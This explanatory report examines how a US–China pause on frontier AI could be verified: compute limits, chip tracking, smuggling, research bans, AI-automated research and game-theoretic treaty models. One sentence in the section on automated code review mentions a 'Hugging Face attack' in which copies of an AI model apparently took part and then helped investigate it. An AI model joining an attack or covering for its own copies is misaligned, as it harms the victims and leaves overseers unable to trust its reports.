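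AI chips are also expensive and use a lot of power. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and nearly all of that power becomes heat. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and large cooling equipment, though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Few buildings of that size have cooling towers, so the site would look unusual from above.

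### The draft treaty step by step

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit the code, data and an estimate of the total compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for activities it judged safe.

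Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. Other proposals are much more permissive. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes three other draft agreements with a fixed limit. One sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the other two set it at 10²⁷, which would probably have allowed even the largest training runs of 2025.

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the treaty's upper limit, including two open-weight models, China's DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). The treaty would let people keep using these existing models but would limit any further training of them to 10²³ FLOP.

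To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Under the treaty, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared site that inspectors could visit. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into shared facilities.

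The treaty's text gives countries 120 days to find and register all these clusters, but an appendix sets out a more realistic schedule for the small ones. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. After that, owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Even a broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction.

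Inspectors would also follow every new chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory where they could not do this would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty. They would need both American and Chinese approval to sell chip-making equipment, even to one another, because a country could buy the equipment, leave the treaty and keep making chips for years. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this plan, but Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

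Finally, inspectors would check what the chips were doing. Companies could use them to run existing models but not for prohibited training runs. If inspectors could not tell which the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

### Which checks are ready?

In an earlier survey of ways to check compliance, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude that most of the methods they examined need years of development. They are still fairly hopeful, because inspectors with enough access to data centres could do much of the same work without new technology.

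Within about a year, governments could set up a register of chips, inspect declared data centres and study satellite images. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Cameras could cover the time between visits. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 to monitor nuclear sites.

Finding out what chips are doing is harder than counting them. One promising method uses the fact that chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, whereas inference needs much less communication. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and limit the flow of data between groups. The chips could still process text queries efficiently but could not work together on a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think the method would need only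 minor changes to existing equipment and would not require inspectors to see a company's code. However, the limits might also interfere with permitted image and video services, and new training methods might need less communication.

Another method is to repeat a sample of the work that a data centre has declared and compare the results. This would need a computing site that both sides trusted not to leak military or commercial secrets, and no such site exists. Engineers could also seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that this would take one or two years to develop and perhaps another year to produce and install. Building equally secure monitoring into the AI chips might take three to five years. Researchers are working on ways to check a cluster's network traffic without a processor that both sides trust,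 as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026).

Location checks have advanced faster. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that engineers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100 chip and that Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald think governments could use such checks within about a year, and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

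The 2024 survey had estimated that the same idea would take two to four years, but it assumed that the most capable state hackers would try to defeat the method. A chip could give a false location if someone stole its secret key or took control of the servers. The method also gives no information about chips that are switched off in a warehouse. It could therefore help against ordinary smugglers well before governments could rely on it to check on each other.

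### How much could 16 chips do?

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, though training never uses all of that capacity. At 40% use, 16 of them perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

A small unmonitored cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50% utilization and less precise arithmetic, which the chips do about twice as fast. On either estimate, the cluster's owner could secretly complete a training run that requires inspectors, but would need years to complete a prohibited one.

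Algorithmic progress would shorten that time. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer would need one twenty-seventh as much compute for the same capability after three years. The 16 chips could then train a model as capable as one trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP in about 67 days instead of five years.

The threefold rate is an average from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. A single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. After three years, the 16 chips would need 226 days if the annual rate were twofold and about two weeks if it were fivefold. Progress could speed up if AI systems did more of the research, or slow down if governments restricted the research.

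In an emergency, the treaty's technical body could immediately lower the training limits or the permitted cluster size, although after 30 days the change would need American and Chinese approval. But a lower limit would require inspectors to find smaller clusters.

### Would violations be nearly undetectable?

After the 2023 open letter, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that violations would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless a whistleblower came forward. Unlike uranium and centrifuges, which are hard to obtain and have few uses, computing power and data are readily available and have many harmless uses. The article was about an American moratorium in which companies would certify their own compliance, with no international inspections or register of chips.

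Its claim is too strong for the largest training runs, since the chips they need are not readily available. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Other estimates suggest the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit.

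The article is more accurate about smaller runs. This table uses the same assumptions as the example above and also assumes that larger groups of chips work together equally well.

| H100s in a hidden site | Power | What outsiders might see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for the same capability after three years of threefold progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or very large chillers | 3 days | 3 hours |
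| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 1 day |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 289 days | 11 days |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | Nothing unusual | 5 years | 67 days |

A site with 1,000 chips is the most worrying case today, because satellites would probably miss it and it could exceed the limit within a month. Larger sites are easy to find only if nobody is hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could conceivably hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though 100,000 would be difficult.

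A secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP would not produce a frontier model. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest runs of 2025 probably exceeded. Inspectors who missed a small violation would therefore have time to find the project before it caught up with the frontier. If training became three times as efficient each year, that margin would shrink to about three and a half months after three years.

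Investigators can also use sales records to find chips, whatever the buildings that house them look like. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

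Whistleblowers would still matter, because a large secret project would need builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might reveal it. But whistleblowers can take many years to come forward, as they did in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

### Smuggling under the American export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that 100,000 to 1 million H100 chips had probably reached China illegally. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but said Nvidia had complied with the controls. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate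 testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that such chips had reached China.

Nobody has a reliable total for smuggled chips. Three days after the hearing, *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026) still described the scale of shipments as unknown. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) covers an inquiry into sales to China worth billions of dollars. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, $3 billion would buy roughly 100,000 chips, so that account is consistent with the lower end of the 2025 estimate.

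American prosecutors have described some of the smuggling methods. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions companies that looked legitimate, transit through Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. In a case against three men linked to Super Micro, prosecutors allege that the smugglers had already sent the real servers to China when they prepared for an inspection by filling a site with dummies that had manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

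The case shows that inspectors need to switch machines on, not just read labels. Avellar and Grunewald suggest another test that dummies could not pass. Officials would pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or other office. If the owner had secretly moved 5% of its chips abroad, 59 requests would give a 95% chance of asking for at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). Nobody uses this check for export controls yet, and it would need an accurate register of who owns which chips.

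Weak enforcement has probably made smuggling easier. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers the controls, has outdated technology and a small budget. The Trump administration requested a 2027 budget of $450 million for the bureau, less than 1% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

Congress is considering tougher rules in the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion, such as location checks or audits. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, has called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But a congressman who supports the bill says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

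The bill's prospects have improved. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee now supports a group of chip restrictions that members want to add to the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version allowed "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, a weakness because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

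Smuggling is strong evidence that paperwork and occasional visits are not enough. It is weaker evidence against a treaty, because the United States currently has to enforce its rules without China's help. If China joined a treaty, its police and customs officers could search for smuggled chips, and companies that used them would also be breaking Chinese law. Chinese enforcement would not help if the government itself wanted to hide chips. Even 1% of the lower estimate would be 1,000 H100s, enough to complete a prohibited training run in a month.

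### What about the chips already sold?

Monitoring factories would not cover the millions of chips that customers already own. Scher and colleagues propose requiring owners to report these chips and checking the reports against sales records. Governments could also buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved them into monitored sites. Most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few large data centres, so authorities could account for most of the computing power long before they found every small cluster.

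A hidden stock of chips could remain useful for years. At one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced only about 0.45% of them each year. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, but an old H100 would still be useful in a secret training run. The size of the hidden stock matters more than its share of the world total, because a developer needs a certain number of chips however many others exist. Every year without an agreement therefore adds to the number of chips inspectors would later have to trace.

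### Training spread over several sites

A developer could also split a training run between several small sites, none of which would attract much attention. This makes training less efficient, because connections between sites are usually slower than those inside a data centre. But Scher and Thiergart expect the methods to improve, and think a government that wanted to cheat would accept the inefficiency.

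The draft treaty would count chips that work together as one cluster even if they were in different buildings. It would also forbid owners to split up their chips to avoid the rules, and would restrict research on training methods that work outside monitored sites. Inspectors would still have to discover that the buildings were connected, so Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips from the factory onwards and search for secret data centres only as a supplement. They also think inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres, which would extend the rules to universities and companies that do not intend to build a frontier model.

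## Could work on AI ideas and software be controlled?

Governments could restrict research on AI methods, but this would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a few researchers can develop an important idea with equipment too small for inspectors to find. Supporters of a halt still want the restriction, because better methods would otherwise let a permitted training run achieve results that once required a prohibited one.

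Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden discoveries. Steady progress would give governments some warning that their limits were becoming too loose, but another invention as important as the transformer might give them very little. Other approaches to AI, such as closer imitation of the brain, might need far less computing power than today's, in which case a limit on chips would do little to stop them.

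The draft treaty would therefore restrict four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training outside monitored sites, more powerful AI chips, and better ways of manufacturing them. A technical body would decide which of this research to allow under supervision and which to prohibit. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

### How much computing power do new ideas need?

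If researchers needed huge experiments to develop new methods, a limit on chips would also restrict research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested whether they do by listing 36 innovations behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in the paper that introduced it. About half took no more compute than OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half of the innovations.

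This table shows how long four of the innovations would have taken at 40% utilization on 16 H100s, the most the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

| Innovation | Year | Compute used in the paper | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's main calculations | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 27 hours |
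| Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for balancing model size and training data | 2022 | 1 × 10²³ FLOP | 190 days |
| Multi-token prediction, training a model to predict several words ahead | 2024 | 4 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 years |

By Barnett's figures, 24 of the 36 innovations took less than 10²² FLOP in total. None of the training runs behind those 24 would have needed permission under a treaty that limited only compute.

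These figures may be too low, because papers usually leave out failed experiments and other researchers may have needed much larger tests to confirm that an idea worked. Thirteen papers did not report their hardware, including ten of the twelve that used the most compute, so the share that eight chips would have allowed is probably somewhat below half. The list also gives a small refinement the same weight as the transformer. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably waste less compute.

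The compute that researchers use to develop new ideas is also growing, by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, and limits at that level might start to slow research. Barnett still concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is more encouraging for anyone who wants to enforce a ban. The researchers trained small language models, swapped individual modern components for older ones, and measured how much more compute the models needed to perform equally well. Most of the modern components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the transformer, improved it about eightfold. Adding estimates from other papers brought the total improvement to less than a factor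 of 100.

That is far below the usual estimate for 2012 to 2023, a factor of about 22,000, which comes from Anson Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), also the source of the threefold yearly rate. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. The transformer's advantage over the design it replaced was about eightfold in their smallest comparison, 29-fold in a larger one, and 352-fold when extrapolated to the training runs of 2023. Together, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the improvement Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

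If this is right, limiting the size of training runs would also slow the improvement of methods, and a hidden cluster would become dangerous more slowly than the threefold rate implies. Researchers would also have trouble recognising the next advance as important as the transformer, because it might look like a minor improvement in a small experiment.

But the largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The paper also leaves out everything since 2023, including recent advances in post-training. And a small secret project could reach the scale at which the transformer shows that advantage, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, by running sixteen H100s for three and a half weeks.

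The two papers are compatible, because an idea can take little computing power to invent but a lot to exploit. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time to train, against 30.8 million for a Llama model that performed no better and was trained on superior chips. The paper takes this as evidence that controls on hardware cannot completely stop AI from improving. However, 16 of DeepSeek's chips would have taken about 20 years to do the same training.

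### How could inspectors check what researchers do?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that people are obeying a ban on research. Eight are meant to expose or deter secret projects. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors because they have the skills to break the rules, such as today's AI companies. Five check what people are doing with monitored chips. The other three are meant to stop the best methods, and AI models that can do AI research, from spreading.

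Whistleblowers are the first choice for finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the money it collects as a result, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families and cancel any contract that forbade them to speak. Relying on whistleblowers is one of the least intrusive methods, since it doesn't require monitoring people who have done nothing wrong. But the commission pays its rewards out of penalties, and a secret government laboratory is unlikely to pay any, so the treaty's members would have to fund the rewards themselves.

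Resident auditors would work full-time inside declared organisations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at an AI company would have a harder job, because a prohibited experiment can look much like permitted work on a medical model. Under the draft treaty, the auditors would come from the United States and China, so companies would worry about losing trade secrets to a foreign rival.

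Inspectors could also interview researchers who used to do work that is now prohibited. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. The draft treaty would let a researcher's home country oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, and would have officials keep track of where such researchers work. The interviews and tracking would seriously intrude on people whom nobody suspects of a crime. Interviews might also fail to catch a good liar, since scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

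Automated code review could protect privacy better than review by a human auditor, because an AI system would read an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only signs of prohibited research. Many programmers already use similar tools to find bugs. Inspectors would have to make sure that the organisation submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the system. They would also need to trust the system. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a similar problem, because they relied on a model whose copies had taken part in it.

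Scher also proposes reviewing all training on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret project might discover a method on a small hidden cluster and then try to make full use of it in a large, monitored data centre, where the review could expose the project. The review would not help if the hidden cluster was big enough for the final training run.

Some of these methods, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, could start quickly, but most of the checks on chips need more development. Scher is uncertain how easy verification would be overall, and warns that governments could misuse the methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The danger is greatest with the more intrusive methods, such as monitoring software on researchers' computers or secure workplaces that ban phones.

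### How much would criminal penalties help?

Inspectors would have less to do if most people stopped voluntarily. Scher expects a ban with criminal penalties to cut the effort on frontier research to roughly 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the government will enforce the law.

The figure is plausible for companies, since few investors or employees would risk prison for a research project. If progress were proportional to effort, researchers with 10% of the current effort would need ten years to achieve the threefold improvement that now takes one, and with 1% they would need a century. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, since the people who continued might be unusually talented or determined, and ten times as many researchers rarely make ten times as much progress.

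Governments would also have fairly few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. David Luan, who led an AI laboratory at Amazon, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to build a frontier model. Governments could offer such people other work as well as threaten them with penalties. In 1994 the International Science and Technology Center began helping former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful jobs, so that they would not sell their skills to other countries.

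About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions know the basics of the field. Most of them could not build a frontier model today, but a few might find an approach that the experts have missed.

### What if AI systems do the research?

A project that uses AI systems as researchers needs fewer people, so fewer people could report it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research problems, such as choosing good training data. The model proposed each experiment, and a separate coding agent ran it on a single H100, for up to 40 hours of chip time in all. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and *TasteVal* compared the models with the best human attempt.

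Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

The test probably overstates the models' ability in some ways. It gave them a well-defined problem and a quick way to score their solutions, whereas researchers at AI companies often have to choose the problem and work out how to measure success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four problems, the efficiency of two earlier models fell by about half, though with so few problems this could have been chance. The models never invented a completely new component in the 540 submissions that the researchers classified,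 but neither did the human experts, who mostly combined published ideas.

Evidence from outside such tests is harder to interpret. METR (2026) cites AI-assisted records in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but cautions that people mostly report successes and that the AI's contribution is hard to compare with human effort.

Every experiment in *TasteVal* ran on one chip, which is the most worrying detail for enforcement. A hidden site with 16 chips could run many such projects, and an AI system doing the research would not resign or claim a whistleblower's reward. Scher points out that a secret project now needs both experts and chips, but would need only chips once AI systems could do the experts' work. Inspectors would then depend much more on finding every small cluster.

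Automation would help inspectors in one respect, because governments could monitor AI systems closely without the legal and moral objections to monitoring people that way. AI companies already scan their models' conversations for prohibited uses, such as help with weapons, and could add AI research to the list. Scanning would work only on monitored chips, and users might disguise their research. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so a secret project could do it undetected.

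### What about models that are already public?

A government could order a company to switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Soviet police had the same trouble with music tapes already in circulation. Users of an open-weight model can also remove the developer's safeguards.

Open-weight models are not far behind the frontier. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best ones had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. The gap may be wider for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute put it at four to seven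 months. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a gap of eight to ten months on tests with secret questions and four to six months on public tests, perhaps because developers can prepare for the public ones.

If open-weight models are also six months behind in designing experiments, and efficiency doubles every three months, the best of them would be roughly a quarter as efficient as Opus 5.5, or a little over half as efficient as the best human experts. Another six months of releases would bring them level with Opus 5.5. A ban that started now would therefore leave the public with a much weaker automated researcher than a ban that started in the middle of 2027.

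Governments could stop companies from releasing the weights of models that are good at AI research. Scher also suggests preventing companies from building such models, for example by requiring that computer code make up no more than 5% of the training data. Programmers would then lose much of what they now use AI for. Chips could also check that a model was on an approved list before running it, but film and music companies have tried similar locks on their products with poor results.

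### Could governments ban the publication of AI research?

A ban on publication would be legally risky in the United States, where the judges in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case treated source code as speech. The closest precedent for a ban is the 1946 law that keeps nuclear weapon designs secret. Its "born secret" rule applies even to information that private citizens develop without access to government secrets.

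The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The government would probably find AI research even harder to classify, because much of it is already public and most of it has ordinary commercial uses.

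Congress would take less legal risk if it forbade certain experiments, withdrew public funding, or required a licence to use large computing clusters. American export rules already treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A 1951 law also lets the government stop inventors from disclosing the contents of their patent applications, and the government has used it on hundreds of inventions related to cryptography.

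Companies could also keep more of their own methods secret. Scher thinks a project that could learn only from open research might start several months behind the frontier. But the most valuable AI secrets are often short enough to remember, so employees could take them to another job.

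## Could the United States and China keep an agreement to pause?

The United States and China might be able to keep an agreement to pause frontier AI for a year or two, but neither government has proposed one. Inspectors could monitor most large stocks of chips, so a big violation would be hard to hide for long. Each country would still want to know that it could respond in time if the other cheated. Whether it could depends on how close the two countries are in AI, and the time to respond would shrink during a pause as both acquired more chips.

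### What would an American pause achieve on its own?

By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. When American government evaluators tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, they estimated the gap at about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

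In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model that made the American lead look much smaller. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead might have collapsed. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up.

Kimi K3 did less well on other tests. In Moonshot's own published results on 35 benchmarks, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes found it far behind the leading American models at hacking. An American lead of several months still seems a fair estimate overall,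 though it may be close to zero for some tasks.

If the United States stopped, China would probably need longer than that to catch up, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. The economist Li Gan, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), models this with a leader, whose capability is *L*, and a follower, whose capability is *F*. The follower's progress each month is

*a* + *δ* × (*L* − *F*).

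Here *a* is the progress from the follower's own research. The rest comes from what the follower learns from the leader (diffusion), and *δ* is the share of the gap it closes this way each month.

Suppose the follower is six units behind and advances one unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower still advances one unit a month at first. Once it is only three units behind, diffusion adds just 0.4 units a month, so its speed falls to 0.6. Near the end, it has almost nothing left to copy and its speed is little more than 0.2. It takes about 12 months to catch up, although it was only six months behind.

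Gan's full model also lets the follower's own research speed up as its AI and its stock of chips improve. Gan took the 12-month result and the six-month lag from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose the model's other numbers to fit them, so the 12 months is not a prediction. With these numbers, about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. If China depends less on American work than that, an American pause would gain less time.

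How useful those 12 months would be depends on whether the first country to finish can prevent the other's AI from causing a catastrophe. If it can, a race at full speed in Gan's scenario has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, which falls to 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research. If it can't, the pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%, because the follower's less careful project continues.

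Some milder American rules could make American AI safer but increase the danger to the world if China kept racing. Gan tests a monthly limit on risk in a deliberately alarming scenario. The limit slows the leader most when its AI is already very capable, so the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%.

### When would both countries prefer to pause?

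Game theorists study choices like this by assigning a value to each outcome for each country. In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to a country and full control of the most powerful AI is worth another 4. The two countries split that 4 equally unless one gets ahead. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's total and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

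The table gives the value to the United States first and to China second.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **US races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused. In this game, a promise to pause won't hold unless something deters cheating.

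The game changes if each government believes that one reckless project is as dangerous as two. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40% whether one country races or both do, and everything else stays the same.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| **US races** | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Now neither country wants to race if it expects the other to pause, because winning is worth less than a shared pause. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both countries might still race out of mistrust. With these numbers, a government should pause only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to pause. Inspections would help by making each government more confident that the other will pause, and they would not also have to make cheating unprofitable.

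If governments thought that any race carried an 80% risk, each would do better to pause even if the other kept racing. People who think nobody can control a superintelligence see the choice roughly this way. So much of the dispute about whether a pause is feasible is about what the leaders of both countries believe, and a serious accident could change those beliefs.

### How long could an agreement last?

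Gan assumes the harder case, the prisoner's dilemma, and asks whether monitoring could make a pause worthwhile for both countries. A country that secretly resumes development gets a payoff of 3.2 if it succeeds. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as the payoff from keeping the deal.

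Monitoring costs money, and neither country would pay more than 1.5 for it, the difference in value between a shared pause (2.5) and a race (1.0). Monitoring has to be more intensive when there is less time to catch a cheater.

The response window, the time a country has to act after its rival begins a breakout, shrinks during the pause. Neither country advances its AI, so the visible gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that breaks the agreement later has more chips to use.

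| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring (limit: 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

At 18.9 months into the pause, the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but inspections would cost so much that both countries would rather race than pay for them.

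Gan chose the values and the monitoring cost for illustration, so 18.9 months is not an estimate of how long a real treaty would last. The effect of changing the assumptions is more informative.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
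| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| The follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |

With cheap monitoring, the agreement does not actually fail at month 31.8. Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, so a country that began cheating at month 31.8 would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted.

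In a supplement, Gan varied inputs one at a time and found that the cost of monitoring and the growth of computing power changed the date most. Governments could influence both by developing better inspection methods in advance and limiting the production of new chips during a pause. Gan's model leaves out limits on chip production because it treats the growth of computing power as fixed.

Gan's analysis also assumes that a cheating country can use its whole research programme in secret. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, most chips would be in monitored sites, and a secret project would have only the chips the country had hidden. The response window could then be much longer than Gan's.

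Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. When monitoring is just good enough to deter cheating, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. A government would probably want that chance to be lower if its rival might take control of the world's most powerful technology. Reducing it to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times what either country would pay in the example. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that the risk of inspectors learning military secrets could be a bigger drawback.

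The agreement also depends on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. The danger is 40% in Gan's game but 80% in the simulation behind it. With the simulation's figures, a country that discovered cheating would be too frightened of a race to restart its own programme. Its threat to restart would become credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If a race carried a 28% risk, the agreement would last almost no time at the original monitoring cost, because the countries would gain too little from it.

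### Would China agree to stay behind?

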